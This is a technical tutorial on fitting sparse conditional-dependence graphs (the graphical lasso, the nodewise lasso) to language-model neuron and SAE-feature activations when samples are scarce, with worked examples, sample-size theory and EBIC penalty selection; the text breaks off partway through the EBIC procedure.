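# Conditional-dependence graphs over neuron activations: choosing the sparsity with EBIC and StARS when samples are scarce

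## What a conditional-dependence graph over activations shows

In a conditional-dependence graph over the activations of an artificial neural network, each node is a neuron, and an edge joins two neurons if their activity still varies together after adjustment for all the other recorded neurons. The standard version is called a Gaussian graphical model, and statisticians have long fitted it to gene activity, brain scans and psychological questionnaires. Researchers have recently begun to fit such graphs to the internal activity of language models. The penalty λ controls how many edges the graph has, and researchers usually choose it with one of two rules. The extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC) scores each graph on its fit, with a deduction for each edge. The Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) finds the smallest penalty at which graphs from random subsamples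 still mostly agree. When there are fewer samples than neurons, much of the graph depends on the choice of λ, including whether any given edge is credible.

### From correlation to partial correlation

The graph is estimated from a table of activations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every token each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A neuron here means one coordinate of that vector. Recording a layer on n samples gives a table with n rows and p columns, one column per neuron. A sample may be a token, a prompt or a whole document. The columns can also be the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to represent activations as a few active entries of a large dictionary.

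The covariance of two columns is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Partial correlation is the correlation left between two columns after linear adjustment of both for every other column. All the partial correlations come out of one operation, the inversion of the covariance matrix. The inverse is called the precision matrix, with entries ω_ij, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Graphical Models for Functional Connectivity Analysis*, give the conversion:

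ρ_ij = −ω_ij / √(ω_ii ω_jj)

The partial correlation of neurons i and j is zero exactly when ω_ij is zero. If the columns are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, a zero also means that i and j are conditionally independent given the rest, so someone who already knew the other p − 2 activations would learn nothing about i from seeing j.

An example with three neurons shows the difference. Suppose B has variance 2, and A and C each equal −B/2 plus independent noise of variance 1, so that A and C each have variance 1.5. These numbers match an example in Waldorp and Marsman (2020), *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*.

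| Pair | Covariance | Correlation | Precision entry | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | −1 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B–C | −1 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A–C | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

When B is high, A and C both tend to be low, so A and C have a correlation of one third. When B is held fixed, only the two unrelated noises remain. A graph of correlations would therefore be a triangle, but the conditional-dependence graph is the chain A–B–C, with no edge between A and C. Waldorp and Marsman read the missing edge as an alternative explanation of the correlation, in which B accounts for everything that A and C have in common.

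The edges in the chain have no direction. The same covariance matrix would result if A drove B and B drove C (with B equal to −(2/3)A plus noise of variance 4/3), so the table cannot show which of the two arrangements holds.

A partial correlation controls only for the other columns in the table. Without column B, the partial correlation between A and C goes back to one third, so an edge appears. Waldorp and Marsman prove more generally that a single unrecorded variable that drives every column joins every pair of columns. Their formula also gives the strength of those edges. If p neurons each equal a shared hidden signal of variance 1 plus private noise of variance 1, every pair has a correlation of 1/2 and a partial correlation of 1/p. With 4,096 neurons that is about 0.00024, and distinguishing it from zero would take tens of millions of independent samples. A hidden cause shared by all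 the neurons therefore produces a complete graph of edges too weak to detect, while one shared by only a few neurons produces a small cluster of strong edges.

Without the Gaussian assumption, zeros in the precision matrix need not match conditional independences. If A is symmetric around zero and C is its square, the two are uncorrelated even though A determines C. If A and C each equal the square of a symmetric B plus independent noise, linear adjustment for B removes nothing, so an edge joins A and C even though they are conditionally independent given B. SAE features are not Gaussian, since they are never negative and are zero most of the time. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, judge the Gaussian model wrong for such data. They reduce each feature to on or off and fit an Ising model, in which a zero coupling between two features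 means they are conditionally independent given the rest, as a zero precision entry does in a Gaussian model.

### Why researchers want such a graph

Plain correlation is easier to use than conditional dependence. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes graphs whose edge weights are Pearson correlations between neurons over the tokens of a text, a construction borrowed from brain imaging. But an edge based on correlation can wrongly suggest direct influence. *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs* (Mateos, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two genes whose activity closely matches because a third gene regulates both. In a language model, the shared cause might be another feature or the topic of the text. Features for "defendant" and "appeal" would fire in the same documents whether or not the network connects them.

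A related problem is that neurons that often rank among the most influential will often do so together, even if they are unrelated. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and counted how often two neurons both ranked among those with the most influence on the predicted next token. They then compared each count with what the two neurons' individual frequencies would predict. This corrects for how often each neuron ranks high, but not for a third neuron that influences both, which is the case conditioning is meant to handle.

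A conditional-dependence graph could also reveal groups of neurons or features that work together. One of the communities that Shilov and colleagues found has six neurons, spread across six layers that contain 86,016 in total. Together they make the model favour a word starting with a vowel after "an", but removing any one of them does almost no damage, so an account of the model neuron by neuron would probably miss what they do. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs also spread a continuous concept such as the year over many features, some active for a particular final digit and others for the decade, which make sense only as a set. A graph in which related features are neighbours would let researchers find such sets without knowing the concept beforehand. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* provides some evidence that this is possible, reporting graphs in which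 many neighbouring features are related in meaning.

It is less clear whether conditioning on other features improves the graph. Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine features known to belong to three concepts: colours, days and temperature. Pearson correlation failed to recover the three groups. The Ising couplings recovered them well, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that the other is, which ignores third features. Nine features are too few to settle the question, but the result is a reason not to assume that a conditional graph must beat a well-chosen pairwise one.

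### More unknowns than samples

With enough data, one could estimate the covariance matrix, invert it, and look for zeros in the inverse. When there are fewer samples (n) than neurons (p), the estimated matrix can't be inverted. *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation* (2018) describes this matrix as a sum of n matrices of rank 1, so its rank can't exceed n. Estimating the means from the same data lowers the limit to n − 1. A thousand prompts recorded on 4,096 neurons thus give a matrix of rank 999 at most. The sample shows no variation in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,097, and inverting the matrix would mean dividing by those zero variances. Maximum likelihood fails too, because the likelihood increases without limit as the model's variance in those directions approaches zero.

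The same obstacle appears in regression. A partial correlation measures how well one neuron predicts another after accounting for the rest. With 4,095 predictors and 1,000 rows, infinitely many sets of coefficients predict the target neuron perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer any one of them.

A graph on p nodes has p(p − 1)/2 possible edges, each an unknown to estimate, so 4,096 neurons have 8,386,560. The thousand-prompt table holds 4,096,000 numbers, fewer than half as many. A full layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons (the units in its feed-forward blocks) and therefore about 103 million possible edges. A dictionary of 131,000 SAE features has about 8.6 billion.

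When n is a little above p, the inverse exists, but *Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties* (2013) describes how small perturbations in the measurements can still change the estimate a lot. Even with plenty of data, sampling error keeps every estimated partial correlation slightly away from zero. The plain inverse therefore always gives a saturated graph, with an edge between every pair, as *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (2016) observes. Zeros appear only when the analyst imposes them with a cut-off or a penalty.

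### Where the scarcity comes from

It is not obvious why samples would be scarce here, since a language model produces activations for as long as someone gives it text, whereas a biologist pays for every tissue sample. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) measured how often features fire on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. That is about 51 million rows, for dictionaries of up to about a million features.

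Samples can be scarce because the table has one row per prompt. This is a natural choice because tokens from the same prompt share a context and so aren't independent samples, and because many questions are about whole prompts, such as whether a statement is true or what emotion a message expresses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used tables of this kind for 113 classification datasets, keeping the activations at each prompt's last token. The paper trained classifiers and drew no graphs, but a graph would be estimated from a table of the same shape. In its experiments on scarce data, the training sets had 2 to 1,024 examples, and the SAEs had 16,000, 131,000 or a million features.

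Samples are also scarce when the behaviour being studied is rare. Kantamneni and colleagues justify their small training sets partly by noting that a researcher may notice an unusual phenomenon in a model and have few examples of it. If a model does something odd in one of every 10,000 conversations, a set of 100,000 conversations yields ten rows, and more computing power helps only to the extent that someone can find or provoke more cases.

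Large dictionaries can leave too little data about pairs of features even when there are many rows, because each feature is inactive on nearly every token. *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a dictionary of 131,000 features, of which an average of 134, or about one in a thousand, were active on each token. Two unrelated features that were each active at that rate would both be active on roughly one token in a million. Even 51 million tokens would then contain only about fifty on which both were active, and those tokens would provide most of the evidence about whether the pair fires together more often than chance. The graph in that post was built from 200 activation samples per feature.

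### False edges, missed edges and the penalty

With so many candidate pairs, even a low error rate per pair produces many false edges. If 4,096 neurons had no conditional dependences and a researcher tested each pair at the usual 5% level, the tests would report about 419,000 edges on average, all of them false. The false discovery rate is therefore a more useful measure. It is the expected share of reported edges that are false, with the share counted as zero when a method reports none. It is paired with recall, the share of true edges that the method reports.

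Suppose instead that the true graph had 20,000 edges, about ten per neuron, and a method reported 5,000, of which 500 were false. Its false discovery rate would be 10% and its recall would be 22.5% (4,500 of 20,000). Neither number means much alone, because a method could avoid false discoveries by reporting no edges, or achieve perfect recall by reporting every possible edge, of which more than 99.7% would be false here.

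Sparse methods use a penalty to move between those extremes. The most common, the graphical lasso, finds the precision matrix that maximizes the Gaussian log-likelihood minus λ times the sum of the absolute values of its entries. *Joint Precision Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a larger λ drives more of the off-diagonal entries to exactly zero.

In the three-neuron example, suppose the sample covariance of A and C is 0.6 instead of the true 0.5, an ordinary error for about 250 samples, and everything else is exactly right. The estimated partial correlation between A and C is then 0.1 instead of zero. With the penalty on the off-diagonal entries only, the graphical lasso returns the false triangle for any λ below 0.447 (the square root of 0.2), the true chain from there up to 1, and no edges at 1 or above. Choosing λ is easy here because the true graph is known and the correct range is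 wide. A researcher with 1,000 prompts and 4,096 neurons has errors in all 8,386,560 covariances, some of them larger than the real associations. Depending on λ, the same data can give an empty graph or a dense one, and the researcher has to choose λ without knowing the true graph.

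## Fitting a sparse graph with fewer samples than neurons

For a fixed λ, the graphical lasso has exactly one solution, even when the samples are far fewer than the neurons. Write S for the sample covariance matrix, with entries s_ij, and Ω for the precision matrix, with entries ω_ij. The method finds the Ω that minimises

−log det Ω + tr(SΩ) + λ Σ_{i≠j} |ω_ij|

The first two terms are the negative Gaussian log-likelihood, up to constants. The trace tr(SΩ) is the sum of all the products s_ij ω_ij, and it grows when Ω has high precision in directions where the activations vary a lot. The log-determinant term lowers the objective as precision increases in any direction.

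The penalty makes a solution possible when n is below p. Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues (2008) prove in *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ₁-penalized log-determinant divergence* that a unique minimum exists for every λ above zero, provided each column has some variance. An SAE feature that never fires in the sample has zero variance, so the researcher must drop it before fitting the graph. Zhang and colleagues ran six R implementations and got numerically indistinguishable estimates, so the choice of software hardly matters.

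### When a pair gets an edge

The inverse of the solution, W, is the covariance matrix that the fitted model implies. Mazumder and Hastie (2011), in *The Graphical Lasso*, set out the conditions that W must meet. In the version above, which leaves the diagonal unpenalised, they are:

- If i and j have an edge, w_ij differs from the sample covariance s_ij by exactly λ. It equals s_ij − λ when the partial correlation is positive and s_ij + λ when it is negative.
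- If i and j have no edge, w_ij differs from s_ij by at most λ.
- On the diagonal, w_ii equals s_ii.

So a pair has no edge when the rest of the graph already reproduces its covariance to within λ. In the three-neuron example with sampling error, the covariances are −1 for A–B and B–C and 0.6 for A–C. At λ = 0.5, the two edges of the chain each have a fitted covariance of −0.5. Since B has variance 2, the chain implies a covariance of (−0.5)(−0.5)/2 = 0.125 between A and C. This differs from the sample value by 0.475, which is less than λ, so A and C have no edge. At λ = 0.3, the chain implies 0.245, which differs by 0.355. This is more than λ, so the false edge appears.

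Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, introduced the standard algorithm, block coordinate descent. It works on W one column at a time:

1. Start with W = S. (If the penalty covers the diagonal too, add λ to each diagonal entry, which also makes W invertible from the start.)
2. Pick a neuron j. Let V be W without j's row and column.
3. Regress j on the other neurons with a lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients β. To do this, update one coefficient at a time: compute z = s_jk − Σ_{l≠k} v_kl β_l, move z towards zero by λ (stopping at zero), and divide by v_kk. Repeat until the coefficients settle.
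4. Replace j's covariances in W with Vβ.
5. Go on to the next neuron, and keep cycling until W stops changing. Then compute ω_jj = 1/(w_jj − Σ_k β_k w_jk) and ω_jk = −β_k ω_jj.

The third step produces the zeros, because it sets a coefficient to exactly zero whenever z is between −λ and λ. With λ = 0.5 in the example, the first regression, of B on A and C, gives two coefficients of −0.238 and changes B's covariances with A and C from −1 to −0.5. The second regression, of A on B and C, gives B a coefficient of −0.25. For C, z is 0.6 − 0.125 = 0.475, so its coefficient is zero and the covariance of A and C drops to 0.125. The regression of C on A and B gives the same result, and W reaches its final values after one cycle.

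The algorithm is sometimes less reliable on larger problems. Mazumder and Hastie found that the precision matrix it returns is sometimes not the inverse of the accompanying W, and that it occasionally fails to converge when started from the solution for a neighbouring λ. They propose variants without these faults. When fitting a long series of λ values, it is worth checking convergence before counting edges.

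### The empty graph and the connected components

A neuron has no edges exactly when none of its sample covariances with other neurons exceeds λ in absolute value. The graph is empty once λ reaches the largest absolute off-diagonal entry of S, which is 1 in the example. On standardised data, S is a correlation matrix, so useful values of λ lie between 0 and 1.

In *Exact Covariance Thresholding into Connected Components for large-scale Graphical Lasso*, Mazumder and Hastie (2011) prove more generally that the graphical lasso solution at a given λ has the same connected components as the graph that joins every pair of neurons whose sample covariance exceeds λ in absolute value. A connected component is a group of neurons linked by paths of edges. The two graphs can differ only in the edges inside a component. At λ = 0.5 in the example, the thresholded covariances form a triangle and the graphical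 lasso gives a chain, but both put A, B and C in one component.

The result matters for interpretation as well as speed. If a layer's graph splits into disconnected groups of neurons, the pairwise covariances alone determine those groups, so a researcher could find them without fitting a conditional model. Conditioning on other neurons affects only which edges appear within each group.

As λ rises, the graph's connected components can split but never merge. However, an edge that is absent at one λ can appear at a larger one.

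Each component can then be solved as a separate, smaller problem, which saves time. Mazumder and Hastie solved for ten values of λ on data with 2,000 genes and 62 samples. When the largest component had about 5 genes, splitting the problem cut the time from 3,866 seconds to 0.02. At smaller λ, with components of up to about 727 genes, it cut the time from 13,214 seconds to 413. *Scalable Computation of Regularized Precision Matrices via Stochastic Optimization* (2015) notes, for a closely related rule, that thresholding helps only if the largest component is small compared with p. Activations may well not meet this condition. If a shared signal gives every pair of neurons a correlation near 0.5, any λ much below 0.5 leaves the whole layer in one component.

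### What standardising the columns changes

The covariance of two neurons depends on the scale of their activations, so the result of comparing it with λ does too. An SAE feature's scale is partly arbitrary, since doubling its activation and halving its dictionary vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If the activations are not standardised, neurons with large variances get their edges first as λ decreases.

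The usual remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation. Nguyen and Basu (2026), in *LARGE*, point out that this is equivalent to keeping the original units and multiplying the penalty on ω_ij by √(s_ii s_jj). Standardising changes the penalty, and it can therefore change the graph. The three-neuron example shows how much, using the exact covariances so that no sampling error is involved:

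| Columns | λ that give the true chain A–B–C | What other λ give |
|---|---|---|
| Original units (variances 1.5, 2, 1.5) | all below 1 | no edges from 1 up |
| Standardised | 0.155 to 0.577 | false triangle below 0.155 |
| A multiplied by 10 | none | A–B alone from 5 to 10, B–A–C from 0.74 to 5, triangle below 0.74 |

Multiplying A by 10 changes no conditional independence, but it makes the true graph impossible to recover. Standardising fixes that, but it also does some harm here, because in the original units even a tiny λ gave the right graph. Nguyen and Basu report that Carter and colleagues found cases in simulations where standardising made the true graph unrecoverable at any λ. The difficulty is that neurons with equal variances can still differ in how much of that variance the other neurons explain, so Nguyen and Basu learn a separate penalty for each neuron. Standardising is probably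 still the better default for activations with arbitrary scales, but researchers should report it, because the same λ has a different effect without it.

### The nodewise lasso

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso*, get a graph from p separate regressions. For each neuron a they fit a lasso on all the others, minimising

(1/2n) Σ (x_a − Σ_b θ_b x_b)² + λ Σ_b |θ_b|

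where the first sum runs over the samples. (Their own formula omits the ½, so their λ is twice as large.) With unlimited data and no penalty, the coefficient θ_b would equal −ω_ab/ω_aa, which is zero exactly when the precision entry is zero. The neurons with non-zero coefficients are therefore the estimated neighbours of a.

The nodewise lasso is close to the graphical lasso. Friedman and colleagues note that step 3 would be the nodewise regression if V came from S instead of the current W. The graphical lasso repeats the regressions with updated covariances until they are all consistent with a single precision matrix. The nodewise lasso runs each regression only once, so b may have a nonzero coefficient in the regression for a while a has a zero coefficient in the regression for b. The AND rule adds an edge between two neurons only if both coefficients are nonzero, and the OR rule adds one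 if either is.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann found little difference between the two merging rules. They simulated 600 samples from a graph with 1,000 nodes, 1,747 edges and at most four neighbours per node. When they set the penalties so that both rules gave the same number of edges, each rule found 1,109 true edges and 2 false ones. But the two sets of true edges shared 907 edges, so about a fifth of the true edges in either estimated graph depended on the merging rule.

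A lasso fitted to n samples needs at most n non-zero coefficients, or n − 1 after subtracting the means. With 1,000 prompts and the means subtracted, each neuron's regression can therefore select at most 999 neighbours, even if the neuron has more. This also limits a neuron to 999 edges under the AND rule, but a hub can have more under the OR rule because other neurons may select it. The graphical lasso does not have this limit.

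With a very large dictionary, a common shortcut is to rank the candidate neighbours of each neuron by correlation and run the lasso on only the top few hundred. Unlike component screening, this shortcut can change the solution. Suppose two neurons B and C have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and A equals B − 0.8C plus noise. The covariance of A and C is then 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the ranking would put C among the last candidates even though it is a neighbour of A. The shortcut can therefore exclude conditional dependences that pairwise correlation misses, and finding these is part of the reason for fitting a conditional graph.

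### Cost at 4,096 neurons and at 131,072 features

Mazumder and Hastie say the graphical lasso takes roughly p³ operations for sparse problems and up to p⁴ for denser ones. When n is below p, Meinshausen and Bühlmann give a total of n²p² operations for fitting the whole nodewise graph at every value of λ. The table leaves out constant factors and assumes 1,000 samples.

| | p = 4,096 | p = 131,072 |
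|---|---|---|
| Memory for one p × p matrix | 0.13 GB | 137 GB |
| Graphical lasso, one λ | 7 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁴ operations | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Nodewise lasso, all λ | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Nodewise lasso, 200 candidates per neuron | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹³ |

At 4,096 neurons either method is feasible. Friedman and colleagues found that the graphical lasso took only about three times as long as the nodewise method on problems of up to 400 variables. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 neurons multiplies p by 32, which increases the computation about a thousandfold for the nodewise method and by a factor of between 33,000 and a million for the graphical lasso. The nodewise regressions are independent of one another, so a researcher can spread them over many machines, and none of them needs the full p × p matrix.

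If λ is large enough, component screening can split the problem into components small enough to solve. Mazumder and Hastie solved a problem with 24,481 genes and 295 samples in about 15 seconds per λ, with the largest component averaging 461 genes. They considered heavy penalties reasonable anyway with so few samples. But a researcher may end up choosing λ to make the computation feasible. For a full SAE dictionary whose features form one large component, the nodewise lasso is the realistic choice.

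### How many samples recovery takes

Suppose now that the samples are independent and that someone has picked a good λ. Ravikumar and colleagues prove that the graphical lasso then recovers every edge, with its sign, and adds no false ones, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. The number of samples must be of order

(d² + 1/θ²) log p

where d is the largest number of neighbours of any neuron and θ is the smallest non-zero off-diagonal entry of the precision matrix in absolute value. (They count the neuron itself in d, which makes little difference.) The true covariance matrix must also meet an incoherence condition, which limits how closely non-neighbours may resemble neighbours. For the nodewise lasso they derive the order (d + 1/θ²) log p from a theorem about single regressions by Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*.

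Wainwright's theorem is unusually precise. When the predictors are independent of one another, the lasso finds the correct s predictors out of p with high probability if n is above about 2s log(p − s) + s + 1, and fails with high probability if n is below it. For p = 4,096, the terms that depend on d come to:

| d | Graphical lasso, d² log p | Nodewise lasso, d log p | Wainwright's threshold for one neuron |
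|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 830 | 83 | 177 |
| 50 | 20,800 | 416 | 882 |

The first two columns omit constants, and the last shows that the nodewise lasso's constant is at least about 2. With 1,000 prompts, the nodewise lasso could in principle handle neurons with 50 neighbours, while the graphical lasso's guarantee would cover only about 10. The real difference may be smaller, because Ravikumar and colleagues suspect that d² is an artefact of their proof, and in their simulations of star-shaped graphs the required sample size grew only slightly faster than d.

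Weak edges often raise the required sample size more than the number of neighbours does. An entry of 0.1 adds 100 × log p, or about 830 samples, to either method's requirement, and an entry of 0.05 adds about 3,300. With d = 10 and a weakest edge of 0.1, the graphical lasso needs about 1,660 samples and the nodewise lasso about 915, so the nodewise lasso's tenfold advantage shrinks to less than twofold. At 1,000 samples, neither theorem covers edges weaker than about 0.09, even ignoring constants. A missing edge in a graph fitted to that many samples is therefore poor evidence that two neurons are conditionally independent.

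The logarithm also depends on the activations having light tails, as Gaussian or bounded variables do. If only their eighth moments are bounded, log p in the theorem of Ravikumar and colleagues becomes a factor slightly larger than p. For d = 10, the figure of 830 would then rise to more than 400,000. This condition is sufficient, and the method may do better in practice. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann added long-tailed noise to their simulated data, the share of reported edges that were false rose only from 0.8% to 1.4% under the OR rule and from 4.8% to 5.2% under the AND rule.

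The failure half of Wainwright's theorem applies only to the lasso, so a better method might still need much less data. *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting* gives bounds that apply to every method, however slow. Identifying 10 neighbours among 4,095 candidates takes about 98 bits of information. If the neighbours explain three quarters of a neuron's variance, each sample supplies at most one bit about which they are, so no method can reliably identify them from fewer than about 98 samples. The lasso's 177 is less than twice that, so a better estimator can't need many fewer samples in this case unless it uses outside knowledge about the graph.

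### Incoherence, and what near-duplicates do to it

More samples don't help if the incoherence condition fails. In the nodewise version, Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider a neuron A and a neuron D that is not its neighbour. They predict D from A's true neighbours, multiply each coefficient by +1 or −1 according to the sign of that neighbour's effect on A, and add the results. The sum must lie between −1 and 1, with some margin. If it lies outside that range for any non-neighbour, the probability of selecting at least one false neighbour approaches one as the samples increase.

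Two near-duplicate neurons are enough to break the condition. Let B and C be independent neurons with variance 1, and suppose that

A = 0.6B + 0.6C + noise
D = 0.98B + 0.15C + noise

with the noises independent and scaled so that A and D also have variance 1. D is nearly a copy of B, with a correlation of 0.98, and also has a slight correlation with C. Given B and C, it carries no further information about A, so the true neighbours of A are B and C. But the sum for D is 0.98 + 0.15 = 1.13.

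The lasso charges λ for each unit of coefficient. One unit of D does almost the same work as 0.98 units of B and 0.15 units of C, which together would cost 1.13λ, so including D lowers the total. With the exact covariances, as if the sample were infinite, the nodewise lasso gives these neighbours for A:

| λ | Neighbours selected for A |
|---|---|
| below 0.071 | B, C and D |
| 0.071 to 0.586 | C and D |
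| 0.586 to 0.678 | D |
| above 0.678 | none |

No value of λ gives B and C as A's neighbours. Over most of the range, the near-copy D replaces the real neighbour B, and D is also the first neuron to enter as λ falls. An edge from A to D would still point to roughly the right signal, so the mistake may be harmless if the researcher only wants groups of related features, but it is serious if the researcher then intervenes on D and expects an effect that comes from B.

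If D had no link to C, the sum would be 0.98 and the condition would barely hold. The sample size required by the graphical lasso theorem includes a factor of (1 + 8/α)², where α is the margin in that theorem's own incoherence condition. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.02 multiplies the required sample size by about 560. Small margins are a realistic concern because SAE dictionaries can contain near-duplicate features.

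The graphical lasso's condition concerns pairs of neurons instead of single neurons, and it is stricter than the nodewise condition in the known examples. In a star whose hub is joined to three other nodes by correlations of ρ, Ravikumar and colleagues show that the graphical lasso's condition holds only for ρ below 0.414 in absolute value, whereas the nodewise condition holds for any ρ short of 1. In a four-node diamond with one edge missing, the limits are 0.20 for the graphical lasso and 0.5 for the nodewise lasso. An earlier result by Meinshausen shows that the graphical lasso fails on this diamond above 0.23, whatever the sample size. In the three-neuron example, the standardised chain has correlations of 0.577, which produce a false edge at small λ in the graphical lasso but not in the nodewise lasso. Ravikumar and colleagues did not know whether the nodewise condition is always weaker.

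### Shrinkage, and why the theorems do not supply λ

The penalty that removes false edges also weakens the true ones. The graphical lasso makes the fitted covariance on every edge differ from the sample covariance by exactly λ. In the three-neuron chain, at λ = 0.5, it gives a partial correlation of −0.28 between A and B instead of the true −0.5. Edge weights from a penalised fit are poor estimates of how strongly two neurons depend on each other. Refitting the selected edges without the penalty can correct this, and in this example it restores −0.5 exactly. Zhang and colleagues review methods that penalise large entries less. The adaptive graphical lasso divides each entry's penalty by a power of a first estimate of that entry, and SCAD reduces the marginal penalty to zero for entries above a set size.

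Shrinkage also makes prediction error a poor criterion for choosing λ. Meinshausen and Bühlmann analyse a case in which one pair of variables is correlated and the rest are independent. They prove that the λ with the lowest prediction error selects the wrong neighbours for that pair with probability approaching 1. A large λ worsens prediction by shrinking the one real coefficient, while a few tiny false coefficients increase the error very little. Cross-validation estimates the λ that predicts best, so it should be expected to give too many edges.

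The recovery theorems give a formula for λ, but researchers can't use it. In Ravikumar and colleagues, the formula depends on the margin α, which depends on the true precision matrix. For 4,096 standardised Gaussian neurons and 1,000 samples, even the most favourable value, α = 1, gives a λ of about 61, and any λ of 1 or more gives an empty graph. The formula falls below 1 only at about 3.7 million samples. The constants in such proofs are chosen to make the argument work, and in their simulations Ravikumar and colleagues set λ proportional to √(log p / n) instead.

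That rule leaves the multiplier open, and the resulting graph depends heavily on it. For 4,096 neurons and 1,000 samples, √(log p / n) is 0.091. If all the neurons were unrelated, about 33,000 pairs would have sample correlations above 0.091 by chance, but the largest would be only about 0.17. Doubling the multiplier from 1 to 2 would then turn a graph with tens of thousands of false edges into an empty one. When some neurons are related, doubling it would also remove many real edges.

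Meinshausen and Bühlmann offer one penalty that a researcher can compute from n, p and the columns' variances. It keeps the probability of falsely joining two separate components of the true graph below a chosen level, and they used it in their 1,000-node simulation. For 4,096 neurons, 1,000 samples and a level of 5%, it is about 0.19 for standardised columns. But it does not limit false edges within a component. If a layer's true graph is connected, as it would be if most neurons have at least some indirect link to one another, the guarantee rules out no false edges. EBIC and StARS instead choose λ by comparing the graphs that different penalties produce from the data.

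## How EBIC sets the penalty

EBIC gives every candidate graph a score, and the graph with the lowest score wins. For a graph with edge set E, containing |E| edges, the score is

EBIC_γ(E) = −2 loglik(E) + |E| log n + 4γ |E| log p

Here loglik(E) is the highest Gaussian log-likelihood that any precision matrix can reach if its entries are zero for every pair outside E. Adding edges never lowers it, so choosing by fit alone would always favor the full graph. The second term is the penalty from the ordinary Bayesian information criterion (BIC), log n per edge. The third term adds a further penalty per edge that grows with p and is scaled by γ, which lies between 0 and 1. With 500 samples and 4,096 neurons, each edge adds 6.2 to the total penalty at γ = 0, 22.9 at γ = 0.5 and 39.5 at γ = 1.

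### Where the extra charge comes from

BIC approximates a Bayesian ranking of graphs. A graph's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over all the precision matrices the graph allows. With many samples, −2 times the log marginal likelihood is close to −2 loglik(E) + |E| log n, apart from terms that stay bounded or are the same for every graph. Ranking graphs by BIC is therefore roughly the same as ranking them by posterior probability when all graphs have equal prior probability.

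Giving every graph the same prior probability favours dense graphs. A graph picked at random from all those on 4,096 neurons includes each of the 8,386,560 possible edges independently with probability one half. The expected number of edges is therefore about 4.19 million, with a standard deviation of only about 1,400. *Discussion of prior-based Bayesian information criterion (PBIC)* (Peterson and Cavanaugh, 2019) shows the same effect in a regression with ten candidate predictors, where BIC's implicit prior centres on models with five.

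*Extended Bayesian information criteria for model selection with large model spaces* (Chen and Chen, 2008) proposed the remedy for regression, which accounts for the number of possible models. At γ = 1, the prior gives every model size the same total probability and divides it equally among the models of that size. For graphs, the prior probability of a graph with k edges is then proportional to 1/C(M, k), where M = p(p − 1)/2 is the number of pairs and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. Taking −2 times the log of the prior adds 2 log C(M, k) to the score. When k is small, there are roughly p^(2k) graphs with k edges (Barber and Drton, 2014, *High-dimensional Ising model selection with Bayesian information criteria*), so the added term is about 4k log p. Raising the prior to the power γ gives the general formula, which reduces to BIC at γ = 0.

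The approximation log C(M, k) ≈ 2k log p is poor for large graphs. With 20,000 edges on 4,096 neurons, the exact value is about 141,000, but the approximation gives about 333,000. Luo and Chen (2011) keep the exact binomial term in their regression version of EBIC (*Extended BIC for linear regression models with diverging number of relevant features*). For this graph, the exact term at γ = 1 would add an average of 14.1 per edge, less than the 16.6 that the usual formula adds at γ = 0.5.

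The usual formula corresponds exactly to a different prior, in which each pair is an edge independently of the others, with odds of 1 to p^(2γ). For p = 4,096 neurons, that prior expects 4.19 million edges at γ = 0, about 2,050 at γ = 0.5 and half an edge at γ = 1. Choosing γ = 0.5 therefore amounts to guessing that the average neuron has one neighbour. Strong evidence in the data can override this guess, but when samples are scarce the guess greatly influences which graph is selected. Peterson and Cavanaugh warn that γ = 1 can be quite conservative.

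This Bayesian interpretation is better supported for regressions than for graphs. *Bayesian Model Choice and Information Criteria in Sparse Generalized Linear Models* (Foygel and Drton, 2011) proves that EBIC and a full Bayesian calculation pick the same sparse regression with high probability in large samples. It describes the corresponding result for Gaussian graphs as an open problem.

### From a path of penalties to one graph

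Scoring every possible graph is out of the question, so the graphical lasso supplies a short list. Foygel and Drton (2010), in *Extended Bayesian Information Criteria for Gaussian Graphical Models*, use this procedure:

1. Find the smallest penalty that gives an empty graph.
2. Take 100 penalties from that value down to a hundredth of it, evenly spaced on a log scale, so that each is about 5% below the last.
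3. Run the graphical lasso at each penalty and keep only the list of edges.
4. Refit each edge set by maximum likelihood with no penalty.
5. Compute EBIC from the refitted likelihoods and keep the graph with the lowest score.

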